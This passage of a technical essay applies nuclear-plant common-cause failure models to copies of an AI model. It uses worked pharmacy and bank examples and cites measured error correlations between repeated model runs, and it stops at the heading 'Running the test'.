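It is often unclear which row applies to real data, because the industry's event records generally omit how the plant tested the components. Degonish calculated the probability that a single cause stops both diesel generators in a pair from starting. His answers ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 in 100,000, depending on the formula and his assumptions about the tests. He compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which a question about a randomly chosen chord of a circle has several defensible answers until someone specifies how to choose the chord.

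Degonish recommends always using the non-staggered formula and correcting the alpha factors when the events are known to come from staggered tests. He assumes that testing a whole group at once is a good stand-in for an unplanned demand on all its components together.

The non-staggered formula also suits AI instances that are used simultaneously. If the pharmacy keeps all three answers to each prescription, every prescription with a known correct answer tests all three instances simultaneously. But an AI operator can produce staggered data unintentionally. Suppose a pharmacist audits one instance's answers each day, taking the instances in turn, and checks the other two answers only after finding a mistake. A prescription that all three instances got wrong is then three times as likely to be found as one that only one instance got wrong. Before calculating alpha factors for the non-staggered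 formula, the pharmacy should divide its count of two-instance failures by two and its count of three-instance failures by three.

### Shock models

The binomial failure rate model describes how shocks cause failures instead of assigning a separate fraction to each number of failed components. On a demand, a shock strikes the group with probability μ. Each component then fails independently with probability p, so the number that fail from the shock follows a binomial distribution. Each component can also fail from causes unrelated to the shock, with probability Q_I.

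Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*, use a more general version that Atwood published in 1986. It adds lethal shocks, which disable every component and which strike with a separate probability ω. Picoco and Rychkov work with rates per hour, but the model has the same form for probabilities per demand. For four components:

Q_1 = Q_I + μp(1 − p)³

Q_2 = μp²(1 − p)²

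Q_3 = μp³(1 − p)

Q_4 = μp⁴ + ω

These are four equations in four unknowns, so the pumps' Q_k determine the shock parameters. Dividing the third equation by the second gives p/(1 − p) = 1/5, so p is 1/6. The equations then give μ = 0.00864, ω = 0.000393 and Q_I = 0.00817. An ordinary shock occurs on slightly less than 1 per cent of demands and gives each pump a one-in-six chance of failing, while a lethal shock occurs about once in 2,500 demands.

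Nearly half of the ordinary shocks disable no pump, and another 39 per cent disable only one. The remaining 13 per cent disable two or more, and only these would look like common-cause failures in a plant's records. This makes μ hard to measure directly, since a shock that does no damage leaves no failure to report, and one that disables a single pump looks like an independent failure.

The example also shows why the model includes lethal shocks. Without them, Q_4 would be μp⁴, or 0.0000067, which is 60 times too low. When p is small, each pump added to a set makes an ordinary shock much less likely to disable the whole set. Here each added pump cuts the probability by a factor of five, so ordinary shocks can't account for a group that loses all four pumps more often than any particular three.

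Picoco and Rychkov converted published alpha factors for a group of four diesel generators and found a p of 0.49, with ordinary shocks about 43 times as frequent as lethal ones. On those figures, ordinary shocks cause about 70 per cent of the shared failures that disable all four generators. They then simulated ten million 24-hour missions and recovered alpha factors close to the published ones. In their simulation, the generators fail at different times after a shock, which the usual models don't represent.

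Shock models allow partial failures but restrict their pattern, because a single value of p has to account for all of them. The models have four parameters with lethal shocks and three without, whatever the group size. For a group of ten, that is far fewer than ten separate parameters. For a group of three, however, the three Q_k can't determine all four parameters of the model with lethal shocks.

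An analyst might choose a shock model when the size of the group could change. The probability of a shock and its effect on each component don't depend on the number of components, so parameter values from four pumps can also be used for a group of ten. The probability that all ten fail would be ω + μp¹⁰, or about 0.0004. Alpha factors for a group of four give no prediction for ten without further assumptions. Being able to make predictions for other group sizes could be useful to an AI operator, who can go from three instances to thirty in minutes. But these predictions depend on the shock mechanism being right, and Picoco and Rychkov say they have not yet validated the model for groups of different sizes.

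The shock mechanism resembles what happens when several instances receive the same input. In two of the pharmacy's error patterns, a difficult prescription acts as the shock, and each instance gets it wrong with probability 0.8 or 0.2, independently of the others. In the pattern where all three instances are always wrong on the same 0.8 per cent of prescriptions, every shock is lethal. Real prescriptions presumably vary more in difficulty, with some misleading one instance in ten and others nine in ten, whereas a model with ordinary and lethal shocks has only two levels of difficulty.

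### The effect of partial failures

The beta-factor model assumes that every shared failure disables all four pumps, so whether it is cautious depends on how many failures the system can survive. The table gives the probability that at least two, at least three or all four pumps fail. The multiple Greek letter, alpha-factor and shock models share a row because their parameters here come from the same Q_k.

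| Model | At least two fail | At least three fail | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0006 | 0.000004 | 0.00000001 |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Multiple Greek letter, alpha-factor or shock | 0.0020 | 0.00055 | 0.00040 |

The beta-factor model overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5 if one working pump is enough. If the reactor needs three working pumps, two failures are too many, and the model with the same β understates the risk by about a quarter because it leaves out the causes that disable exactly two or three pumps.

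Voting systems are vulnerable to this error because two wrong answers out of three give the pharmacy a wrong verdict. Causes that mislead exactly two instances therefore matter as much as causes that mislead all three, but the beta-factor model leaves them out. The model better suits a system in which any one correct instance can prevent the harm, such as one where a single "unsafe" answer stops a prescription.

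### Alpha factors for separate causes

An ordinary alpha factor averages over every cause of failure, which is a drawback when the analyst already knows the cause. Suppose a pump has failed because of a maintenance error, and the NRC wants to know how likely the error was to disable the other pumps too. Ordinary alpha factors would include data on failures from floods and design flaws, and Ma and colleagues report that the nuclear industry objected to this.

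O'Connor and Mosleh proposed extending the alpha-factor model to treat causes separately. Idaho National Laboratory later studied alternative models for the NRC, among them a partial alpha-factor model and a general dependency model. Ma and colleagues say that the laboratory recommended the causal alpha-factor model, which keeps the ordinary equations but calculates a separate set of alpha factors for each cause i:

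α_k,i = (events from cause i that disable exactly k components) / (all failure events from cause i).

The ordinary alpha factor is the weighted average of the causal ones, where the weight w_i is the share of all failure events that come from cause i:

α_k = Σ w_i α_k,i.

The NRC's database has five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an overall α_2 of 0.0107 in a group of two. The values by cause are 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for the environment. All three exceed the overall figure because each is a share of its own group's failures, and the other two groups lower the average.

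Suppose the pharmacy runs four instances and collects 100 failure events. In 20 of them, all four instances confused two similar drug names. The other 80 were slips in adding up doses, and only one of these affected all four instances. The overall α_4 is 21/100, or 0.21, but splitting the events by type gives 1 for drug names and 0.0125 for arithmetic. If the pharmacy adds an ordinary program that catches similar names, the overall α_4 should fall to about 0.01. The overall figure alone would not show that a single repair could help so much.

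The causal alpha-factor model needs more parameters. A group of four needs three independent alpha factors for each cause, plus the weights, so five causes require 19 numbers in addition to Q_t. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, find that the nuclear data are too sparse to estimate so many parameters. They measure uncertainty with the error factor, which is roughly how many times larger than the middle estimate the true value could plausibly be. They would treat values with an error factor above 20 as undetermined. About a quarter of the published causal values exceed that threshold, and 5 per cent have an error factor above 10,000.

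Sorting events by cause is also difficult, because the database allows only one cause per event. Wishart and colleagues discuss a pump that failed in high humidity after staff had left its control cabinet unsealed and a steam pipe had leaked, so maintenance and environment both contributed. They also found a common-cause event recorded as a manufacturing error, although one of its three individual failures was recorded as age or wear. AI failures are also hard to assign to a single cause. If an instance misreads an ambiguous prescription, the wording and the model's weights probably both contributed.

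Extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's water intake, has the strongest coupling in their review, with an α_2 of 0.219, about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues argue that these failures don't belong in a parametric model because they follow from an identifiable event that the analyst can model explicitly. For the same reason, an AI system's alpha factors exclude hosting outages.

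The NRC's handbook generally advises against using causal alpha factors, except in some sensitivity calculations. One of its objections would hold even with unlimited data: a causal alpha factor describes how far a failure spreads once it has occurred, not the probability that a known flaw will cause one. If the pharmacy discovers that its model confuses two drug names, an α_4 of 1 for that cause means that all four instances will be wrong whenever the confusion occurs. To find out how often that will happen, the pharmacy has to check how many of its prescriptions contain those names.

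## What the models say when nearly every failure is shared

Copies of one model given the same input may have a common-cause fraction β close to 1, meaning that nearly every failure is shared. The failure models still work at such values. A small change in β then hardly affects the chance that every copy fails, but it can change the chance of at least one failure by a factor of 100.

### The limit of fully shared failure

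At the limit, any cause that disables one component disables the whole group. For the four pumps, each of which fails on 1 demand in 100, the models then agree:

| Model | Parameters at the limit | Probability that one cause disables all four |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-factor | β = 1 | βQ_t = Q_t |
| Multiple Greek letter | β = γ = δ = 1 | βγδQ_t = Q_t |
| Alpha-factor | α_4 = 1, the others 0 | 4 × (1/4) × Q_t = Q_t |
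| Shock | ω = Q_t, with Q_I and μ both 0 | ω = Q_t |

The same holds for a group of any size m. With α_m = 1 and Q_m = Q_t, the group behaves like a single component that fails on 1 demand in 100.

The equations still hold at this limit, but the result depends only on Q_t. Halving Q_t makes the loss of all four pumps half as likely, whereas it would make the loss 16 times less likely if the pumps failed independently. Errors in Q_t also carry over directly to the result, because redundancy no longer provides any margin.

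In the multiple Greek letter model, β = 1 means that every component failure is shared with at least one other component, which is not enough to reach the limit. If β = 1 and γ = 0, the pumps always fail in pairs, and all four fail only when two separate pairs fail on the same demand. That happens about once in 30,000 demands, compared with once in 100 at the limit. So an operator who finds that no copy ever fails alone has not shown that all the copies fail together.

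### The most that extra copies can achieve

Under the beta-factor model, the all-fail rate, which is the share of demands on which every member of the group fails, is

P(all m fail) ≈ βQ_t + ((1 − β)Q_t)^m.

Extra copies shrink only the second term, so the all-fail rate never drops below βQ_t. A single copy fails at rate Q_t, so adding copies can cut the rate by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.9, if a single copy fails once in 100 demands, both copies in a pair fail together once in 111, and adding a thousand more copies would not noticeably lower that rate.

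The improvement from adding copies can exceed a factor of 1/β if some shared causes disable only part of the group. In the multiple Greek letter example, the pumps had a β of 0.1, but only 40 of every 100 shared failures disabled all four, so the limit for that group is 1/(βγδ), or a factor of 25.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) derive a similar limit for a majority vote among parallel answers from one model. In their main example, each answer is wrong with probability ε. With probability ρ, all the answers share one random draw and are right or wrong together. Otherwise, each answer has its own draw. As the number of answers grows, the error rate of the vote falls towards ρε. This is the beta-factor floor, with ρ in place of β and ε in place of Q_t.

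In this example ρ is also the correlation between any two answers, but Anchan and Sen warn that the correlation alone does not determine the floor. They illustrate this with an error rate of 5.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.12. If the dependence comes from a single shared draw, a large vote is wrong on 0.7 per cent of tasks. Other patterns of dependence with the same error rate and correlation give floors from zero to about 3 per cent. In the worst case, each answer is wrong slightly more than half the time on about 3 per cent of tasks, so a large enough vote nearly always gets those tasks wrong. Voting then reduces the error rate by a factor of only 1.8, compared with the 8 expected from 1/ρ.

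The computing power for extra copies could instead let one instance reason for longer. Anchan and Sen show that, with the same computing power, a large number of copies does better if the floor of the vote's error rate is below the error rate that a single instance approaches as it reasons for longer. If longer reasoning could cut the 5.5 per cent error rate in the shared-draw example to 2 per cent, copies would do better only if ρ were below 0.36. If failures are fully shared, the vote is no more accurate than one answer, so longer reasoning does better if it reduces errors at all.

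### Harm from every copy failing and harm from any copy failing

The 1/β limit applies to harm that happens only if every copy fails, such as a dangerous prescription that any one of several copies could have stopped. Other harms need only one failure, so each extra copy is another opportunity for harm. For example, if a bank gave each of 1,000 copies access to a different customer's account, a single leak would be a serious incident.

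Engineers call the first arrangement a parallel system and the second a series system. The difference matters for nuclear plants because an earthquake shakes all the components at once. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Reliability Analysis of Complex Systems under Earthquake Conditions*, correlation between components raises the failure probability of a parallel system and lowers that of a series system. The agency compared an older method with one that accounts for correlation in both kinds of system, and found that the older method may considerably overstate the probability of core damage.

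Suppose each of the bank's 1,000 instances handles one task per round and fails with probability Q_t = 0.0001. Under the beta-factor model,

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − βQ_t) × (1 − (1 − β)Q_t)^1000.

| β | At least one fails | All 1,000 fail | Expected failures per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | Practically never | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 0.005% | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.009% | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 0.0099% | 0.1 |
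| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The last column is constant because β affects only how failures are grouped. A million rounds produce about 100,000 failures whatever the value of β. At β = 0, they are spread over about 95,000 rounds. At β = 0.9, 90,000 of them occur in 90 rounds, and the other 10,000 are spread over about 10,000 rounds. At β = 1, all 100,000 occur in 100 rounds.

As β rises from 0.9 to 1, the all-fail rate rises by about 11 per cent, while the chance of at least one failure falls a hundredfold. The difference comes from unshared failures, which are few in each instance at β = 0.9 but add up across 1,000 instances. Even at β = 0.99, they account for most of the rounds in which any instance fails.

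This makes it hard to estimate β precisely enough. An operator who examined 50 failures of one instance and found that the others failed every time could reasonably conclude that β is close to 1, but a β of 0.95 would produce the same record about 8 per cent of the time. With that β, the bank has a failure in about 0.5 per cent of rounds, 50 times as many as at β = 1.

### When a high β is cautious

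Analysts who lack data often choose a pessimistic value for β. β = 1 is the pessimistic choice for harm that needs every copy to fail, because redundancy then gives no protection, but it is the most optimistic choice for harm that any copy can cause. A bank that chose β = 1 to be safe would expect a leak in 1 round in 10,000, when the true figure could be almost 1 in 10.

A bound that doesn't depend on β avoids this problem. However the failures are related,

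P(at least k of m fail) ≤ mQ_t / k.

On average, mQ_t components fail per demand. If k or more failed together with probability above the bound of mQ_t/k, those occasions alone would push the average above mQ_t. When harm requires every copy to fail, k = m and the bound is Q_t, which matches the β = 1 result. Setting k = 1 gives 10 per cent for the bank, just above the 9.5 per cent for independent failures.

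The bound also applies to majority votes, where neither extreme value of β reliably gives a cautious estimate. Each of the pharmacy's three instances is wrong on 0.8 per cent of prescriptions, so at least two can be wrong together on up to 3 × 0.8 / 2 = 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if every failure were shared by all three.

Real systems often combine both kinds of harm. Seismic analysts sometimes assume that identical components in a plant always fail together in an earthquake. *The Confirmation for the Assumption of Full Seismic Correlation* explains that this is cautious for a single reactor, where the fault tree combines the failures of redundant components only through "and" gates. At a site with several reactors, an "or" gate higher in the tree combines the reactors, so the assumption may no longer be cautious.

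The same thing can happen with AI instances. Suppose the bank arranges its 1,000 instances in 500 pairs. Both instances in a pair check the same transaction, and the bank loses money if both fail in any pair.

| How failures are shared | Chance that at least one pair fails |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0005% |
| Fully, across all 1,000 instances | 0.01% |
| Fully within each pair, not between pairs | 4.9% |

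The last row is by far the worst, and it is plausible. All 1,000 instances have the same weights, but only members of the same pair have the same transaction. A single β can't represent this arrangement, so the analyst needs one value for sharing within pairs and another for sharing between them.

Assuming a high β can also mislead an operator who is deciding whether to remove copies. At β = 1, the predicted all-fail rate stays the same when three copies are reduced to one. If β is actually 0.1, the rate rises about tenfold. A low β is the cautious assumption for this decision because it predicts a larger increase in the all-fail rate.

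### Failures of some copies but not all

The beta-factor model has no partial failures, so it leaves out every cause that would disable between 2 and 999 of the bank's 1,000 instances, such as a flaw that affects only transactions in one currency.

Suppose the bank's staff can repair up to nine failures in a round but not ten. Under the beta-factor model, ten or more instances practically never fail in one round unless all 1,000 do, so the chance of an unmanageable round is at most 0.01 per cent at any β. The bound in the previous section is 1 per cent. The true chance would reach that bound if some cause disabled exactly ten instances in 1 round in 100, with each instance equally likely to be among them, and each instance would still fail with probability 0.0001. The beta-factor model can therefore understate this risk by a factor of 100, and no choice of β corrects the error.

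Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, measure how much such models can differ for large groups of components. They set six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise β, the share of a component's failures in which the same event also disables one particular other component. The ordinary β counts failures shared with any other component, so it can be higher. For the pumps in the multiple Greek letter example, the ordinary β is 10 per cent and the pairwise β is about 6 per cent.

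In a group of 30 components with a pairwise β of 50 per cent, the average number that fail in the first failure event ranges from 1.94 to 15, depending on the model. The lowest figure comes from a model with only independent failures and lethal shocks, which Lagos and Ávila identify as the beta-factor model applied to the whole system. In that model, 30 of every 31 failure events disable a single component, and the other disables all 30. The highest comes from a model in which every failure results from an ordinary shock that disables each component with probability one half.

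The two models give identical predictions for any two components, so tests on pairs of copies could not distinguish them. But their predictions differ for the loss of the whole group. A single event that disables all 30 components happens about once every two average component lifetimes in the beta-factor version, and about once every 540 million lifetimes in the ordinary-shock version.

Alpha factors can describe any such pattern, but a group of 1,000 instances requires 999 independent alpha factors as well as Q_t. At β = 0.9, a million rounds would supply only about 10,000 failure events to estimate them from.

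A shock model with lethal shocks has only four parameters. Suppose 10 per cent of an instance's failures are independent, 50 per cent come from lethal shocks and 40 per cent come from ordinary shocks. Suppose also that an ordinary shock disables each instance with probability 0.01, which means ten instances on average. Then Q_I = 0.00001, ω = 0.00005, μ = 0.004 and p = 0.01. An ordinary shock almost never disables exactly one instance, so β is still 0.9.

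| Model, with β = 0.9 and Q_t = 0.0001 | At least one fails | At least ten fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-factor | 1.0% | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| Shock | 1.4% | 0.22% | 0.005% |

The shock model makes an unmanageable round about 25 times as likely, but the loss of all 1,000 instances less likely. It needs only two extra parameters instead of 998 because it assumes that all ordinary shocks are equally severe. Lagos and Ávila include models with shocks of varying size that need just one parameter besides the average lifetime. These rely on even stronger assumptions about how the sizes vary, which an operator would have to check against records of large joint failures.

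### Why testing more copies adds little evidence

When nearly every failure is shared, the calculated probability that all copies fail depends mostly on the estimate of Q_t, and testing more copies on the same inputs does little to improve that estimate. Having a thousand copies read one prescription is only one test of any failure they all share, because either all of them will have it or none will.

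Suppose the pharmacy wants to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that its model errs on fewer than 1 prescription in 10,000. It would need to test the model on about 30,000 different prescriptions, drawn at random from its normal work, and find no errors.

The pharmacy could also get 30,000 answers by giving 30 prescriptions to 1,000 copies. If all the answers were correct, it would have good evidence that a copy errs on its own in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 answers. But it would have only 30 trials for errors that all the copies make together, enough to show that these occur on fewer than about 1 in 10 prescriptions. A model whose copies were all wrong on 5 per cent of prescriptions would pass this test about one time in five.

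Some repetition is still useful, because running only one copy can't show whether failures are shared. With the same 30,000 runs, the pharmacy could give 15,000 prescriptions to two copies each. Finding no errors would put the rate of shared errors below about 1 in 5,000, and if there were errors, the pharmacy could see whether both copies tend to make them. But running more copies won't reveal that the model confuses the two drug names if none of the test prescriptions contains them.

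## Estimating the parameters for copies given the same input

Nuclear analysts have to wait for failures, because they can't recreate the bad batch of lubricant that disabled two pumps. An AI operator can produce its own failure records by giving one input to any number of fresh instances and counting how many fail. A few runs on each of many inputs are enough to measure how often copies given the same input fail together.

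### The failure propensity of an input

The failure propensity θ(x) is the probability that a fresh instance fails on input x. If the pharmacy gives one prescription to 100 instances and 20 get it wrong, θ is about 0.2 for that prescription.

For a given input, separate instances fail independently, because the software makes a new set of random choices for each one. Two instances both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and k instances all fail with probability θ(x)^k. Their failures are dependent overall only because θ varies between inputs. One failure is a sign that the input is difficult, which makes a second failure more likely. Write E[ ] for the average over the inputs that the system receives. Then

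Q_t = E[θ]

P(k given instances all fail) = E[θ^k]

P(a second instance fails, given that the first did) = E[θ²] / E[θ].

In the pharmacy example, if θ is 0.2 on 4 per cent of prescriptions and zero on the rest, a second instance fails 20 per cent of the time when the first has failed. If θ is 0.8 on 1 per cent of prescriptions and zero on the rest, the second instance fails 80 per cent of the time when the first has failed. A copy that makes no random choices gives the same answer every time, so θ is always 0 or 1. Then θ² equals θ, and the second instance always fails when the first does.

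The input x must include everything the instances share, such as the system prompt, the version of the weights and any documents they retrieve. If the pharmacy updates its medicines database halfway through a test, the earlier and later runs have different inputs even though the prescription is the same. The instances must also be separate from the start. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *When More Sampling Hurts* that attempts with a long shared opening are more alike than attempts that branch early.

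### Lessons from programs written by separate teams

The failure propensity comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Supporters of this method hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs.

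If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, but a shared fault did not always produce shared failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited precision. The mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail together on only eight inputs. Counting joint failures is therefore more informative than looking for common faults.

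Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers, among all who might have done the job, whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random then both fail with probability E[θ²], which equals E[θ]², the value if failures were independent, only if θ is the same for practically every input. They compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

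Small variations in θ across inputs can greatly increase the number of programs a majority vote needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because θ varies, achieving that rate takes 17 programs.

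Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their values of θ, since measuring them would have meant paying many teams to write the same program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have now made it cheap enough for people to try many versions of a program written to one specification. Measuring θ for instances of a model is easier still, because each run costs very little and is a fresh draw from the answers the model could give, equivalent to another randomly chosen team.

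Programs and instances also differ in whether they fail consistently on the same input. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program which fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. If three particular programs happen to have faults in different places, the system that uses them keeps that advantage. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives only an average over all the sets of programs that the teams might have written. The pharmacy's instances make new random choices for every prescription, so for them the average describes the system actually in use.

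Copies given identical text fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, because E[θ²] is never less than E[θ]². *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that programs developed by different methods could in theory fail together less often than independent programs would. Each method has its own propensity, θ_A or θ_B, and programs from the two methods fail together with probability E[θ_Aθ_B]. This probability is small if the inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other. An operator could look for the same effect by giving instances different prompts or by using a panel of different models.

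### A worked example

Suppose the pharmacy considers a cheaper model. It takes 1,000 prescriptions with known correct answers, gives each one to four instances, and gets these results:

| Instances wrong | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 847 | 43 | 28 | 27 | 55 |

Of the 4,000 answers, 400 are wrong, so Q_t is 0.1. The four instances form six pairs on each prescription, or 6,000 pairs in all. Both instances are wrong in 28 + (3 × 27) + (6 × 55) = 439 of these pairs, so E[θ²] is 0.073. If one instance is wrong, a second is wrong with probability 0.073 / 0.1 = 0.73.

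The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two instances given the same input:

ρ = (E[θ²] − Q_t²) / (Q_t(1 − Q_t)) = (0.073 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.7.

The correlation ρ is 0 if every input has the same failure propensity and 1 if every propensity is either 0 or 1. Rearranging the formula lets us use a published correlation to calculate the chance that a second copy fails given that the first has failed, which is Q_t + ρ(1 − Q_t). When failures are rare, this is almost equal to ρ.

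All four instances were wrong on 55 of the 1,000 prescriptions, so the pharmacy can read that rate directly from its results. To predict what ten or 100 instances would do, it needs an assumption about how θ is spread across prescriptions. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta-factor model. The number of failures on each input then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with two parameters:

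a = Q_t(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.043

b = (1 − Q_t)(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.386

If j instances have already failed on an input, the next one fails with probability (a + j) / (a + b + j). For the first four instances, this gives 0.10, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.89. Their product, 0.054, is the estimated chance that all four fail, close to the observed 0.055. The probability rises because each failure makes it more likely that the prescription is one of the few that nearly every instance gets wrong.

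The pharmacy could instead use the beta-factor model and set β to 0.73, which roughly matches the results for pairs.

| Model, with Q_t = 0.1 | At least two of three fail | All four fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.028 | 0.0001 | Practically never |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.7 | 0.096 | 0.054 | 0.015 |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.73 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Fully shared failure | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

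The beta-factor model overstates the chance that all four copies fail by about a third, and the chance that all 100 fail by a factor of nearly five. It understates the failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote, again because it doesn't allow for partial failures. Under the beta-binomial model, voting reduces the pharmacy's wrong verdicts only from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent.

Using the ordinary β instead of this pairwise value would not help. In a group of four, an instance shares 89 per cent of its failures with at least one other, so β would be 0.89 and the estimated chance that all four fail would be 0.089.

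The vote figures are calculated as if there were only two possible answers. If wrong answers can differ, the correct one may win with less than half the votes. Bay and Yearick found this in the records of a small model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. It was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45 per cent. An operator whose instances give open-ended answers should therefore record what the wrong answers were as well as how many there were.

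### Chance coincidences and alpha factors

An alpha factor is a share of events that each have a single cause, so the pharmacy's results can't be converted directly into alpha factors by counting each prescription with a wrong answer as one failure event. If two pumps happen to fail separately on the same day, a nuclear analyst can read the reports and record two events. But the pharmacy's results don't show whether two wrong answers on the same prescription had a common cause.

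The mistake is easiest to see when no failures are shared. Four independent instances with a Q_t of 0.1 would fail in pairs on about 5 per cent of inputs by chance. Counting each of these as one shared event gives an α_2 of 0.14, when the true value is zero. The analyst then adds the usual terms for separate causes that coincide, which counts the coincidences a second time. The calculated chance that all four fail is about 0.0008, eight times the true value.

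The simplest remedy is to state that these alpha factors describe joint outcomes from any cause, and to leave out the terms for coinciding causes. An analyst who wants to separate the two can subtract the joint failures that chance alone would produce. Two given instances of the cheaper model fail together on 73 prescriptions in 1,000, and chance would account for 10 of those. At a correlation of 0.7, the double counting adds less than 1 per cent to the estimate for all four instances, so it matters mainly when few failures are shared.

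### Correlations measured in real models

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven openly available models. Each model judged whether proposed solutions to problems agreed with the correct answers, which is similar to the pharmacy's task of classifying prescriptions. Each model judged 250 solutions ten times under each of three prompts, at a setting that left some randomness in its answers.

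On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Zhang and Martinez measured ρ separately for right and wrong solutions because a model that was always correct would otherwise have seemed highly correlated, having accepted every right solution and rejected every wrong one. Larger models did not have noticeably lower correlations. With the main prompt, the smallest model had the highest ρ, and a model about 26 times its size had the second highest. The models' own ratings of each item's difficulty explained little of the variation.

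Correlated runs carry less information than independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would estimate the average failure rate equally well:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

However many runs there are, it can't exceed 1/ρ. Ten ratings from Zhang and Martinez's models were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Bay and Yearick analysed existing records of 10,000 attempts by two Llama 3 models at each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, found values of about 0.45 to 0.60 on GSM8K for three other models. One of these models had a correlation of 0.61 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and 0.79 on yes-or-no questions.

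The table converts some of these correlations into the chance of a second failure. These studies measured correlations between correct answers, which are equal to the correlations between failures. The first row is calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts of joint failures.

| Source and test | Failure rate | ρ | Chance that a second fails, given one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, separately written programs | 0.07% | 0.02 | 2% |
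| Bay and Yearick, Llama-3-70B on GSM8K | 7% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Bay and Yearick, Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | 23% | 0.47 | 59% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | 21% | 0.59 | 68% |
| Bay and Yearick, Llama-3-70B on MATH | 52% | 0.61 | 81% |
| Bay and Yearick, Llama-3-8B on MATH | 73% | 0.48 | 86% |

A 2 per cent chance of a second failure was enough to refute independence for separately written programs, and the chance for the AI models is at least 45 per cent. The values in the last two rows are high partly because the models failed on most MATH problems anyway.

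These correlations come from differences in difficulty between problems. Bay and Yearick also checked whether a single problem's propensity changes from one session to the next, which would undermine the assumption that runs are independent once the input is fixed. They compared five sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. The run-to-run correlation was about 0.0007, so θ was practically constant for each problem. This supports the assumption, but only for one small model at one setting, and it does not cover services whose operators change the software between sessions.

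All the Llama models in these records date from 2024 and make many mistakes that current models avoid. Copies of a stronger model could share their few errors more or less often than these copies did, so an operator should measure its own model instead of using a value from the table.

### How far the beta-binomial can be trusted

Yu and colleagues fitted the beta-binomial to four runs on half of their GSM8K problems, then used it to predict how often a majority of 32 runs would be right on the other half. The predictions were off by 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 points for a model that assumed independence. A prediction that is off by 4 points would be tolerable for a system that fails on a fifth of its tasks, but useless for one that has to fail less than once in 1,000.

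Predictions for large groups are less certain because they depend on the few inputs with a θ close to 1. Ten instances will all fail on an input with a θ of 0.95 60 per cent of the time, so a test with ten runs can hardly distinguish that input from one that no instance will ever get right. But 100 instances would almost certainly produce at least one correct answer on the first input and none on the second.

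In the 10,000-attempt records, Llama-3-8B was wrong on 23 per cent of single attempts at GSM8K. If one attempt was wrong, another was wrong 59 per cent of the time, so a beta-factor model matched to pairs predicts that every attempt will fail on about 14 per cent of problems, however many attempts are made. But at least one attempt was right on practically every problem. On MATH, every attempt failed on about 2 per cent of problems. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, and they help only if something can recognise the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. The floor of βQ_t is a property of the beta-factor model, and the rate at which real copies all fail together can be well below it.

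The effective sample size describes how precisely repeated runs measure the average failure rate. The chance that all k copies fail depends on E[θ^k], which can keep falling as copies are added, long after the effective sample size has levelled off. Ten copies can therefore protect better than two even when their effective sample size is below two.

### Running the test

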